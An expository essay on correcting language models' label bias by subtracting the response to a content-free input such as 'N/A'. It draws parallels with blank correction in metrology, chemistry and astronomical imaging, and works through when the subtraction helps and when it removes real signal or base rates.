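# Correcting Bias in AI Outputs by Subtracting the Response to a Null Input

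## What a null input measures

Null-input correction is a way to remove a language model's built-in bias toward certain answers. A user gives the model an input that carries no information about the question, such as the string "N/A", records the response, and subtracts it from the model's responses to real inputs. The idea comes from measuring instruments. If an empty kitchen scale shows 12 grams, every weight will be 12 grams too high, so the cook zeroes the scale first.

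The standard example comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). Its prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3 contained two short film reviews with their labels, "Subpar acting." (Negative) and "Beautiful film." (Positive), followed by "N/A" where a new review would go. "N/A" leaves nothing to judge, so an unbiased model should give each label a probability of 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

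Here "N/A" is the null input and 61.8% is the null reading. Subtracting the reading is easy, but explaining the 11.8 points above 50% is harder. They could come from an accident of the prompt's wording, the model's response to the string "N/A" itself, or something the model has learned about reviews that the user would rather keep.

### How a model scores a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Such a model can be used as a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin explain that one can judge a sentence's sentiment by ending a prompt with something like "The sentiment of the sentence is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next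 word. Placing labelled examples earlier in the prompt often helps, and it doesn't change the model's trained parameters.

The model does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score for each token, the logit, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary. When only two labels matter, that total drops out, since it sits under both probabilities:

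log [ P(Positive) / P(Negative) ] = logit(Positive) − logit(Negative)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two labels. Guo and Yuan (2026) point out in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that the equality is exact. The log-odds is zero when the model is evenly split and above zero when it favours Positive. GPT-3's probability of 61.8% for Positive gives log(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48.

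Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, divides each label's probability by the probability the label receives on null inputs in the same prompt. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so the division is a subtraction on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the review − log-odds for the null input

Suppose the model gives a lukewarm review a 58% probability of Positive, which is a log-odds of 0.32. Subtracting the null input's log-odds of 0.48 leaves −0.16, which converts back to 46% Positive, so the label flips to Negative. Dividing each label's probability by its probability under the null input gives the same answer. For Positive, 0.58 / 0.618 is 0.94, and for Negative, 0.42 / 0.382 is 1.10. Rescaling the two so that they sum to one gives 46% Positive again. Subtracting the probabilities themselves generally gives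 different numbers.

In terms of log-odds, the correction only moves the threshold for answering Positive. An uncorrected model answers Positive when the log-odds exceed zero, and a corrected one does so when they exceed some reference point. Guo and Yuan show that a family of methods has this form and differs only in how the reference point is set. Contextual calibration sets it using null inputs, while batch calibration uses the average score over a batch of real inputs.

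### Where the lean came from in 2021

Zhao and colleagues looked for this bias because GPT-3's accuracy was so erratic. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version and four labelled reviews in the prompt, changing only the order of the reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%. In one prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

They traced the swings to three habits:

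- **Frequent labels in the prompt.** If most of the examples were Positive, GPT-3 mostly answered Positive. On a fact-recall test, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers already in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.
- **Labels near the end.** Three Positive examples followed by a single Negative one produced Negative nearly 90% of the time, so recency could outweigh the majority.
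- **Words common in the training text.** On a topic test with 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often a label's name appears in ordinary text correlated moderately (0.67) with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

These results come from a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the size of the swings should not be assumed to hold for current systems. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reordered examples for open models of up to 27 billion parameters and for GPT-5-nano. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly as much as when they swapped in different examples. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier swings, because a standard deviation is smaller than the gap between the best and worst order. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct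 answer to multiple-choice questions from option A through to option D. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy shifted by up to 56.9 points for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering were barely affected.

Models' bias toward particular answers has shrunk most in those that are large or reason before answering, but it is still easy to find in others. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found a moderate bias toward "No" on yes-or-no questions and a strong bias toward one of the three options in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Larger and instruction-tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly.

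The 2021 explanation has held up less well than the observation. Guo and Yuan gave five open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters prompts with equal numbers of each label in alternating order, which removes the majority effect. The models still favoured one label, sometimes completely. When the labels were the words "circle" and "square" and the prompt held eight examples, all five answered "circle" to every query. An odd number of alternating examples gives the prompt one extra positive label and puts it last. The 2021 explanation predicts that models will then favour that label more, but several favoured it less.

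Word frequency did no better. Where one label word was clearly more common than the other, frequency predicted the direction of the lean in 7 of 14 cases, the same as chance. But the response to a prompt containing only the answer slot, with no examples or query, predicted the direction in 28 of 37 cases. I think this is decent evidence that a null input measures a real property of a model, even when nobody can say what caused the lean.

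### Signal plus offset

Zhao and colleagues found that the bias usually just shifted the model's scores. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews, good and bad, a high probability of Positive, but it still gave the good ones higher scores. Because the model could tell the reviews apart, raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% was enough to reach 94% accuracy.

That suggests a model with two terms. Write s(x) for the log-odds the language model gives on input x, with the rest of the prompt held fixed:

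s(x) = g(x) + b

Here g(x) is the signal, which carries the information the user wants, and b is the offset, which is the same for every input. If a null input carries no signal, then g(null) = 0 and the null reading is s(null) = b, so subtracting it from s(x) leaves g(x).

Real scores alone cannot show how much of each score is signal and how much is offset, because adding 0.3 to every signal and subtracting 0.3 from the offset gives exactly the same scores. The null reading separates the two only if we assume that "N/A" has zero signal and that the offset stays the same when a real review replaces "N/A".

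There is fair evidence that a shared offset exists. Guo and Yuan studied 45 cases in which a model gave nearly the same label to every input. From the scores in each case they subtracted a single number, the average log-odds over the test inputs, and predictions became balanced again in all 45. Centring scores tends to balance predictions anyway, but accuracy also recovered in 36 cases, which could not have happened if the signal had been lost. This supports the two-term model, but it does not show that a null input finds the right b, because the average came from real inputs.

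The additive model is also only approximate. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one for the pull of each position in a list of 20 options, and averaged over rotations of the list, which should cancel the pull. If the terms only added, reversing the list would then change no answers. After averaging, reversal still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on another, down from about 33% on both.

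### Two ways for the subtraction to go wrong

The null input may not be neutral. If "N/A" carries some signal, the subtraction leaves g(x) − g(null), and every corrected score is off by the same amount. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting the open model GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its sentiment predictions toward Positive. We would expect this if the string counts as mildly negative, perhaps because it often means that something is missing. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a clearer example from tasks where the model must decide whether one text follows from another. With "N/A" in both slots, the model leans toward "entailment", which is a sensible answer for two identical texts and therefore a poor estimate of the model's offset.

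The other danger is that the null reading accurately measures a lean worth keeping. Suppose 90% of the messages in a mailbox are ordinary and 10% are spam. A model that gives a blank message a 90% chance of being ordinary matches the base rate. If that reading is subtracted, a message the model scored as 80% ordinary drops to 31% and goes to the spam folder. The 50% target in the film-review example made sense because the test set had equal numbers of good and bad reviews. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), contextual calibration assumes that label probabilities for a content-free input should ideally be uniform. Zhang and colleagues warn that their correction, which estimates the lean from real inputs, lowers accuracy when one label is far more common than the others.

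In some cases, a model's lean on a null input could be either an error or roughly accurate. When Fei and colleagues fed GPT-J random English words, it gave "hate" and "neutral" about equal probability, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words came from a dataset of tweets collected for hate-speech detection. The two classes in that dataset were nearly balanced, so the lean was an error. They also imagine a model that sorts patients into "sick" and "healthy" from medical descriptions, where clinical vocabulary alone would make it lean toward "sick". That lean would do harm when screening people at random but might be roughly right on a hospital ward, and the response to the null input can't be used to tell the two settings apart.

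### Two meanings of "calibration"

Most of this literature calls the subtraction "calibration", which already had another meaning in machine learning. In the statistical sense, a model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that their goal is distinct from this. They were thinking of voltage meters and weighing scales, which need zeroing before use.

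Removing a model's lean toward certain labels and positions does not necessarily fix its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lean on a 20-way task of sorting banking queries, the calibration error fell only from 0.251 to 0.223. On a second task it rose slightly. They reduced it to 0.088 on the banking queries by using labelled examples to fit a temperature, a single number that scales all the scores. A temperature changes the model's confidence but not its top answer, whereas subtracting an offset can change the answer.

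### Where people apply it

Label scores are the simplest place to subtract a null response, and *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) still uses contextual calibration as a baseline there. In text generation, researchers run the model a second time without the image, document or question, and subtract the second set of next-token logits from the first at every step. They also subtract a baseline from the activations, the lists of numbers that pass between the model's layers. With labels, a user who knows the base rate at least knows what an unbiased null reading would look like, but there is no such obvious target for a paragraph of text or a layer of activations.

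## How measurement science decides whether to subtract a blank

The kitchen scale is an easy case because the pan is visibly empty and the 12-gram offset stays the same whatever the cook weighs next. Chemists and astronomers can seldom be sure of either condition, so they have worked out rules for when to subtract a blank.

### The basic rule

Eight international organisations agree on the terms and methods of measurement through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its standard vocabulary defines a *blank indication* as a reading from something similar to the object under investigation, in which the quantity of interest "is supposed not to be present" or does not affect the reading. A chosen blank may not be similar enough, or the quantity may affect its reading after all. "N/A" is not much like a film review, and the results of Fei and colleagues suggest that it is not quite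 neutral either.

The vocabulary lists "background indication" as a synonym for "blank indication". IUPAC, the international union of chemists, distinguishes blank from background because a blank in analytical chemistry is a physical material that someone measures. An astronomer who measures the sky beside a star gets a background reading without using such a material.

The same vocabulary defines a correction as "compensation for an estimated systematic effect". A systematic effect shifts repeated readings in the same direction, so averaging more readings does not remove it. JCGM notes that the compensation can be a number to add, a factor to multiply by, or a value from a table. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which national bodies voted on between April and July 2026, still has entries for both terms.

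JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call the GUM, gives guidance on handling systematic effects. Before reporting a result, people should look for these effects and correct for each one that they recognise and that matters at the accuracy they need. They must then include the correction's uncertainty in the uncertainty of the result. The guide's example is a voltmeter that changes the voltage it measures because it draws current. An engineer can calculate the change from the resistances in the circuit, but those values come from other measurements, so their uncertainty makes the correction uncertain too.

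If the errors in a reading and a blank are independent, their uncertainties combine like this:

u(corrected)² = u(reading)² + u(blank)²

Suppose the scale shows 512 grams, give or take 2, and the empty pan shows 12, give or take 1. The corrected weight is 500 grams, give or take 2.2. Subtracting is worthwhile here because it removes a 12-gram error and adds only about 0.2 grams of uncertainty.

The trade gets worse when many results share one blank. If the cook's reading of the empty pan was a gram too high, every later weighing comes out a gram too low, and averaging a hundred of them doesn't remove the error. JCGM gives a similar example, in which a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If their errors were independent, the ten resistors joined end to end would have a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. Because they share the standard's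 error, the total uncertainty is 1 ohm. Likewise, if a user subtracts a single null reading from the results for ten thousand reviews, any error in that reading shifts all of them in the same direction.

Offsets can also drift after measurement. The OIML Bulletin (2026), a journal of legal metrology, lists this drift among the uncertainties that remain after a laboratory makes its corrections.

### Eurachem's roadmap

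On a quick reading, the GUM seems to tell laboratories to correct whatever they can. *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, gives working chemists more cautious advice. "Bias" here means the difference between the average of a laboratory's readings and a known reference value, which is zero for a blank.

The first step in the leaflet's roadmap is to decide whether the bias is negligible. If it is, the laboratory should leave it alone, since removing or correcting it takes resources. If it isn't, it is best to eliminate the bias by changing the method, for instance by replacing a contaminated chemical. For a language model, that would mean rewriting the prompt, although Guo and Yuan's balanced prompts show that bias can remain. The laboratory should consider correction only when elimination is impossible or impractical. Even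 then, regulations may require or forbid correction, and the chemist decides only where they do neither.

Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting a bias whose cause is unknown. Without the cause, a chemist knows only that the bias was present in the samples already checked, not which other samples will have it. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues attributed GPT-3's bias to habits that later predicted the bias of newer models poorly, so a user who subtracts a null reading today is mostly correcting a bias of unknown cause.

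The leaflet is stricter about size. A laboratory should not correct for a bias whose size it cannot reliably determine, because an unreliable estimate may make the results more uncertain. The estimate also has to hold for every kind of sample the method covers. If a test reads 2 units too high in tap water and 5 too high in seawater, subtracting a single number cannot correct both. The equation s(x) = g(x) + b has the same requirement, because b must be the same for every input x.

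The chemist then has to choose between subtracting and dividing. A bias that stays the same at every concentration needs an additive correction, and one that changes with concentration needs a multiplicative one. A blank can't show which is needed, because its concentration is zero and any factor multiplied by zero is still zero. A null input has the same limitation. It may reveal that a model's log-odds are all shifted by 0.48, but it won't reveal whether the model also exaggerates every difference between reviews by half.

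The last test is whether correcting lowers the total uncertainty. Eurachem considers a correction meaningful only if its own uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the bias in. A 12-gram offset that the cook knows to within 1 gram easily meets this condition. A 1-gram offset known only to within 3 grams does not, because ignoring it leaves an error of about 1 gram, while subtracting it introduces an error of about 3 grams.

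A laboratory that decides not to correct a bias can do nothing, report the bias separately, or widen the stated uncertainty to cover it. *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends widening the uncertainty when the mechanism behind the bias is not fully understood or not repeatable.

### Pavese's objection

The GUM assumes that once a laboratory has corrected for an effect, the remaining error from that effect is zero on average. *Corrections and Input Quantities in GUM-Compliant Models* (Pavese, 2012) calls this a very strong assumption. It holds only if the corrections compensate exactly, and comparisons between laboratories measuring the same quantity often don't support it. When the main problem is ignorance about the effect, an uncertain correction can make a good value worse. Pavese considers it much less risky to leave the value unchanged and increase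 its uncertainty. National laboratories already do this when a discrepancy between them stays unresolved, under their arrangement for recognising one another's measurements.

Pavese also quotes a warning from chemistry that, without a known mechanism, it may be unsafe to correct one material using a bias measured on another. This applies directly to null inputs, because the correction takes a bias measured on "N/A" and subtracts it from the outputs for other inputs.

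JCGM's guide states that a corrected result is still only an estimate, partly because the correction is imperfect, and that nobody can know the remaining error exactly. The correction's uncertainty allows for this. The guide says that widening the uncertainty instead of applying a known correction "should be avoided" except in very special circumstances.

A worked example shows why. Bošnjaković, Karahodžić and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement models involving additive or multiplicative corrections*, took a Slovenian laboratory's calibration data for a vacuum gauge and assumed, for the sake of the example, that the reference pressure needed a correction of 0.05%. They handled the correction in three ways, with these results for the gauge's error near the top of its range, at about 10,900 pascals:

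| Treatment | Gauge error (Pa) | Uncertainty (Pa) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the correction | −1.2 | ±1.5 |
| Leave it out and widen the uncertainty | +4.3 | ±6.5 |
| Ignore it | +4.3 | ±1.1 |

Ignoring the correction gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the corrected value. Widening the uncertainty is safer, but the result is about four times less precise than the corrected one. Near 11 pascals, the bottom of the range, applying the correction hardly changes the value, because the correction is about 0.005 pascals and its uncertainty is 1 pascal.

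Widening the uncertainty also has a technical problem. The usual formula adds the square of the uncorrected bias to the square of the ordinary uncertainty and takes the square root. *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster, 2019) shows that the result is not a standard uncertainty, so it should not be used as one in later calculations. The paper also notes that the GUM does not recommend what uncertainty to report for an uncorrected result.

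The GUM's position is more convincing than Pavese's when a laboratory can realistically estimate the uncertainty of its correction, as with the vacuum gauge. Otherwise, Pavese's objection is a serious one. JCGM itself acknowledges that an unrecognised effect adds to the error but isn't included in the stated uncertainty. Null readings seem closer to Pavese's case. If a user runs the same "N/A" prompt through a model a hundred times, the label scores will be practically identical. This suggests that the uncertainty is close to zero, but it doesn't show whether "N/A" was the right prompt to use.

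Pavese himself proposes including each correction in the calculation as another uncertain quantity, rather than treating corrections as a separate preliminary step. The range of possible values for a correction need not centre on zero.

### What goes into a blank

Chemists have long had to think about what to run as a blank. When a laboratory tests urine for a drug, chemists call the rest of the sample the matrix, and its components can change the detector's signal. *Blanks in Method Validation* (Cantwell, 2025), a supplement to Eurachem's guidance, describes several blanks that differ in how much of the real measurement they reproduce.

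A reagent blank contains only the solvents and chemicals that would reach the detector along with a sample. It shows whether they produce a signal, and chemists often use it to zero an instrument, but it can miss contamination from earlier handling. A procedural blank goes through the whole analysis, usually with water in place of the sample, so it also picks up contamination from tubes and equipment. Of the three, only a matrix blank contains urine, which would come from someone who has not taken the drug. Cantwell considers matrix blanks necessary for a realistic estimate of the interference in real samples, but warns that they may be hard to get.

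Samples can also be contaminated before they reach the laboratory. To check for this, a sampling team can carry clean water, called a field blank, to a river, open it there, handle it exactly like the river samples and bring it back. A transport blank makes the same trip but stays sealed. If the field blank is contaminated and the transport blank is clean, the contamination probably occurred during sampling.

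Sometimes no true blank exists. A single pesticide test may cover hundreds of compounds, and the laboratory may be unable to find a food sample free of them all. Other compounds are so widespread that no clean matrix exists. The studies Cantwell cites on this point are about phthalates, which manufacturers add to plastics. The ingredients of processed foods also vary so much that a blank for one food may not suit the next.

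Cantwell gives laboratories a sequence of fallbacks:

1. Find a matrix that contains a small amount of the compound, measure that amount, and correct for it. The laboratory can use repeated analyses for this, or a more sensitive method, or ask another laboratory.
2. Make an artificial matrix. This works for seawater, which chemists can imitate by dissolving the right salts in water.
3. Go back to developing the method and choose a different kind of calibration, such as adding known amounts of the compound to the sample itself.

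Some laboratories have instead calibrated without any matrix and applied a factor to correct for its absence. They must show that the instrument's response is linear with and without the matrix and that the relationship between the two responses is stable, and they must keep checking that the factor is still valid.

The first fallback depends on knowing how much of the compound the imperfect blank contains, which is a problem for text. The matrix blank for a film review would be a review with everything except an opinion. If someone wrote one, there would be no independent way to measure how much opinion remained.

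### Dark frames and flat fields

Subtracting even a perfect blank has a drawback, which is easy to calculate for astronomical cameras. A camera's sensor counts electrons that light has knocked loose, but heat frees some as well. This dark current depends on the sensor's temperature, and the electrons it adds accumulate during the exposure. Astronomers measure it by taking a dark frame, an exposure with no light reaching the sensor. The dark frame should have the same temperature and exposure time as the picture, because both affect the number of stray electrons.

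*Real dark current*, a guide from the software project Astropy, allows a dark frame's exposure to differ from the picture's only if the dark frame is longer and is scaled down. Scaling a short one up is a mistake because it also multiplies the random noise from reading out the sensor. In one of the guide's cameras, that noise is about 10 electrons per pixel. The camera's dark current is only 0.01 electrons per second, so a 10-second dark frame is nearly all noise. Multiplying that frame by 100 to match a 1,000-second picture would raise the noise to 1,000 electrons per pixel, when the dark current to be removed is only 10 electrons.

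When an astronomer subtracts a dark frame from a picture, the noise increases because the errors in the two are unrelated. If each has 10 electrons of noise, the difference has √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 electrons. Averaging dark frames first reduces the added noise. The mean of 16 dark frames has 10/√16, or 2.5 electrons of noise, and subtracting it from the picture gives a total of √(10² + 2.5²), or 10.3 electrons.

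For this camera, the result of Eurachem's last test depends on the exposure time and the number of dark frames. In a 1,000-second picture, the dark current adds 10 electrons to each pixel. An uncorrected picture has this offset of 10 and noise of 10, for a typical error of 14.1. These figures leave out the random variation in the dark electrons themselves, which is smaller. Subtracting one dark frame leaves the error at 14.1, while subtracting the mean of 16 lowers it to 10.3. In a 100-second picture, the offset is only 1 electron and the uncorrected error is 10.05. Subtracting the mean of 16 dark frames then raises the error slightly, and the astronomer would need to average more than 100 to lower it.

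Averaging 100 short exposures of the same object reduces the noise to 1 electron, so the 1-electron offset becomes just as important. But subtracting the same averaged dark frame from every picture adds the same error to each, and averaging the pictures does not reduce that error.

Newberry (1991), in *Signal-to-Noise Considerations for Sky-Subtracted CCD Data*, traced these losses through a full sequence of corrections for a typical camera of the time. For a faint signal of 467 electrons, correcting with single calibration frames gave 59% of an ideal detector's signal-to-noise ratio, and correcting with perfectly known offsets gave 72%. Better blanks cannot recover the remaining loss, because subtracting the average number of stray electrons does not remove their random variation.

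An offset may also differ from pixel to pixel. In one of Astropy's cameras, the electronics emit light that adds several thousand counts in one corner of the sensor, while pixels elsewhere typically show fewer than 10. About 0.1% of pixels in another camera are "hot", with a dark current at least 100 times the usual level. Subtraction corrects a hot pixel if its dark current is steady. If it isn't, the guide recommends excluding the pixel from the analysis.

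Pixels also differ in how strongly they respond to light, which a dark frame cannot show. To correct for this, astronomers use flat-fielding. They photograph an evenly lit surface, scale that image so that its average is 1, and divide their dark-subtracted images by it. If a pixel has 90% of normal sensitivity and a dark count of 50, light worth 1,000 electrons gives a reading of 950. Subtracting 50 and dividing by 0.9 recovers 1,000. Treating the lost sensitivity as an offset, by adding 100 electrons after subtracting the dark count, would also give 1,000 at this brightness, but light worth 100 electrons would come out as 190.

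The two corrections also add noise differently. Subtracting a frame adds the same amount of noise at any brightness, so it degrades faint signals most. Division degrades bright signals more. In Newberry's example, dividing by a flat field cut the signal-to-noise ratio of a bright pixel from 95.0 to 87.3, and that of a faint one only from 12.83 to 12.81.

### When the reference contains the signal

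A dark frame contains no starlight, so subtracting it can add noise to a picture but cannot remove a star. When astronomers photograph planets around other stars, however, the subtraction they use can remove a planet's light. A mask in the telescope blocks most of the star's light, but the rest forms bright speckles that can hide a planet. To remove the speckles, astronomers collect reference images with similar ones, extract their common patterns, fit those patterns to the new image and subtract the fit.

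Pueyo (2016), in *Detection and Characterization of Exoplanets Using Projections on Karhunen-Loève Eigenimages*, distinguishes two ways in which this removes part of the planet. Over-subtraction can happen even when the references show other stars and contain no trace of the planet. Write A for the planet's image and Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the speckle patterns. What remains of the planet after the subtraction is

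A − Σ ⟨A, Zₖ⟩ Zₖ

where ⟨A, Zₖ⟩ measures how much the planet's image overlaps with pattern k. Any part of the planet that a combination of speckle patterns can reproduce disappears along with the speckles, and the more patterns the astronomer uses, the more they can reproduce.

Pueyo demonstrated this by adding an artificial point of known brightness to data from the Hubble Space Telescope. With too few patterns, the speckles hid the point. With 50, the point was visible but some speckles remained. With 200 to 400, the speckles were gone, but the point had faded so much that its measured brightness was wrong by a factor of three. Calculating how much light the fit had absorbed brought the estimate back to within about 5% of the true brightness.

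Self-subtraction happens when the references contain light from the planet. Astronomers often use a star as its own reference by turning the telescope between exposures. The speckles turn with the telescope, so they stay in the same place in the image while the planet moves. Subtracting one exposure from the other should therefore remove only the speckles. But if the planet has moved by less than its own width, its two images overlap, and the subtraction also removes some of its light. If the reference contains 40% of the planet's light, only 60% remains.

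This loss is harder to undo because the patterns themselves depend on the planet's brightness. Pueyo's main result is a way to predict the loss when the planet is fainter than the speckles. For brighter planets, the prediction works only with a less aggressive fit.

In *Probing the Outskirts of M Dwarf Planetary Systems*, Bogat, Schlieder and colleagues (2025) surveyed nine stars with the James Webb Space Telescope and had to choose between using each star as its own reference and using other stars. The telescope could turn by only about 10 degrees, so when they used a star as its own reference, each nearby source appeared with a dark copy on either side. Close to the star, these copies overlapped the source and removed part of it. Using other stars avoided this, but the speckles matched less well. They relied mainly on other stars, masked any visible companions in the reference images, and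 limited themselves to six patterns to lower the risk of removing something real.

In the one case that Bogat and colleagues examined closely, other stars were better references than the star itself at nearly all distances from it. Close to the star, a single well-matched reference worked about as well as the whole library, because the additional stars matched less well.

Language-model users face a similar choice of reference. "N/A" contains none of the opinions in the reviews, but it is a poor match for them. Batch calibration subtracts an average taken from real reviews, which matches them closely but contains some of the opinion the user is trying to measure.

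## When subtraction removes bias and when it removes signal

The correction can help even with an imperfect reference, as long as the null reading is close enough to the model's offset. Suppose a model has an offset of 0.5 and reads two film reviews, one mildly good with a signal of +0.3 and one mildly bad with a signal of −0.3. It scores them 0.8 and 0.2, so it labels both Positive. If the null reading is exactly 0.5, subtracting it recovers +0.3 and −0.3, and both labels are correct.

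### Five conditions for a valid correction

That result depends on five conditions, and small changes to the example show what happens when each one fails.

Subtraction works only if the offset adds the same amount to every score. Suppose the offset is 0.5 for most reviews but 1.0 for those that name a famous actor. Subtracting 0.5 leaves a mildly bad review that names one at +0.2, which is still Positive. Subtracting 1.0 corrects that review but moves a mildly good one that names no famous actor to −0.2. When the offset depends on the input like this, no single number corrects every score, as in the tap water and seawater example.

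Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, found signs of such interactions in a task where models had to choose a pronoun. Adding a little context that should have made no difference shifted the models' choices. In 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, the choices still depended on the context after the analysis allowed for any shift in each answer taken alone. So context sometimes seems to do more than add a constant.

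Null and real inputs must also share the same offset. If the offset is 0.5 for real reviews but 0.1 for "N/A", subtracting the null reading leaves the mildly bad review at +0.1, and the model still labels it Positive. To measure how much of the offset a null input captures, Guo and Yuan took 38 cases in which a model gave at least 95% of queries the same label, and divided the null reading by the average log-odds for real queries. Their test sets were balanced, so this average is a reasonable estimate of the offset. The median ratio was 74% in the cases that contextual calibration repaired and 46% in the cases that it didn't.

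The null input must carry no signal. If "N/A" has the full offset of 0.5 but also counts as mildly negative, with a signal of −0.4, the null reading is again 0.1 and the mildly bad review again ends at +0.1. A user who sees only the null reading can't tell which of the two problems caused it.

The bias estimate must be precise enough. Suppose a user can choose from many null inputs, with readings that average 0.5 but range from 0.1 to 0.9. A user who picks one with a reading of 0.9 will shift the mildly good review to −0.1 and label it Negative.

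Finally, subtraction helps only if the user doesn't want the offset. If 62% of the reviews in a collection are Positive, that base rate has a log-odds of about 0.5, the same as the model's offset. The model's original scores then combine the base rate and the wording correctly. A review with a signal of −0.3 is still 55% likely to be Positive, but subtraction would label it Negative, so the labels would be less accurate overall.

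### How good the null reading has to be

No real null input will meet these conditions exactly, so it helps to know how much error a correction can tolerate. Write the null reading as

null reading = b + m + noise

where b is the true offset for real inputs and m is the mismatch. The mismatch includes any signal in the null input and any difference between its offset and that of real inputs. The noise averages zero and has variance v.

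Without a correction, every score is off by b, and the squared error is b². Subtracting the null reading removes b but leaves the mismatch and the noise, which have an average squared error of m² + v. Subtraction therefore lowers the squared error only if

m² + v < b²

Suppose m = 0.2 and v = 0.09, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The corrected squared error is 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.13. If the true offset is 0.5, the uncorrected error is 0.25 and subtraction nearly halves it, but if the offset is 0.3, subtraction raises the error from 0.09 to 0.13. The break-even offset is √0.13, or about 0.36, which would turn an even split into 59% Positive.

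This extends Eurachem's rule about uncertainty by adding the mismatch. Since repeated runs of one null prompt barely differ, v is best estimated from the spread between null inputs that seem equally reasonable, such as "N/A", an empty string and a dash. If their errors are independent, averaging three of them reduces v from 0.09 to 0.03, and the corrected error falls to 0.07. Subtraction then helps even when the offset is 0.3. But averaging does not reduce a mismatch that all the null inputs share, so with m = 0.2, correcting an offset below 0.2 is not worthwhile however many null inputs are averaged.

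The rule has two limits in practice. The first is that a user observes only the null reading, not the offset b or the mismatch m. A reading of 0.5 could come from an offset of 0.5 with no mismatch, or from an offset of 0.3 with a mismatch of 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as labelled examples.

Reducing the squared error doesn't always change the labels. Suppose the offset is 4 and the null reading captures 46% of it, or 1.84. Subtracting the reading cuts the squared error from 16 to 4.7. But if the signals all lie between −1 and +1, the remaining offset of 2.16 is still enough to give every input the same label. This probably happened in many of the cases that Guo and Yuan could not repair with a null input.

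### Subtracting only part of the reading

A user can also subtract a fraction λ of the null reading. Suppose there is no mismatch. A fraction 1 − λ of the offset then remains, and the correction adds λ times the noise, so the average squared error is

(1 − λ)²b² + λ²v

A larger λ removes more of the offset but adds more noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best compromise:

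λ = b² / (b² + v)

With b = 0.3 and v = 0.09, the best fraction to subtract is one half. The squared error is then 0.045, compared with 0.09 for subtracting either everything or nothing. If b rises to 0.5, the offset is larger relative to the noise, and the best fraction rises to 74%.

The formula requires b², which a user could estimate from null readings on many similar prompts. If there is no mismatch, the average squared reading equals the average b² plus v, so the best single fraction for those prompts is 1 − v/(average squared reading).

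A mismatch changes the best fraction of the null reading to subtract. In the harmful case above, where b = 0.3, m = 0.2 and v = 0.09, subtracting 44% of the reading gives a squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.09 for no correction. Partial subtraction works so well because the null reading is too high on average. If m were −0.2, the best fraction would be 30% and the error would be 0.081, only slightly better than with no correction.

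With labelled examples, a user can skip the formula and pick the correction strength that gives the highest accuracy. *Batch Calibration* did this for its own correction on 13 language tasks, and average accuracy rose from 74.3% at full strength to 75.3%. Accuracy rose on six tasks but fell on five, so choosing the strength from a limited sample introduces its own error.

### When the offset is a base rate

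Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why an offset can be worth keeping. For two labels it has the same form as the two-term model:

log [ P(Positive | x) / P(Negative | x) ] = log [ P(x | Positive) / P(x | Negative) ] + log [ P(Positive) / P(Negative) ]

The first term on the right is the evidence, which compares how likely the text x would be as a Positive review and as a Negative one. The second term is the prior, which depends only on how common the labels are. An input that is equally likely under both labels provides no evidence, so its log-odds should equal the prior.

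A null reading of 90% Negative would be correct if 90% of real inputs were negative. Contextual calibration moves every such reading to 50%, which replaces the model's prior with equal base rates. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) makes this assumption explicit. It divides the model's label probabilities by the model's prior, which it estimates by having the model write 100 new inputs and averaging the label probabilities for them. It should then multiply by the true base rate, but a handful of labelled examples is too few to estimate that rate, so it follows earlier work and assumes the labels are equally common.

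Statisticians had a fuller version of this correction long before language models. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, considered a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then used where the disease is rare. On the log-odds scale, their correction is

corrected log-odds = original log-odds − old prior + new prior

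where both priors are log-odds. Subtracting a null reading does the first half of this and leaves out the second, which is harmless only if the new base rate is 50%.

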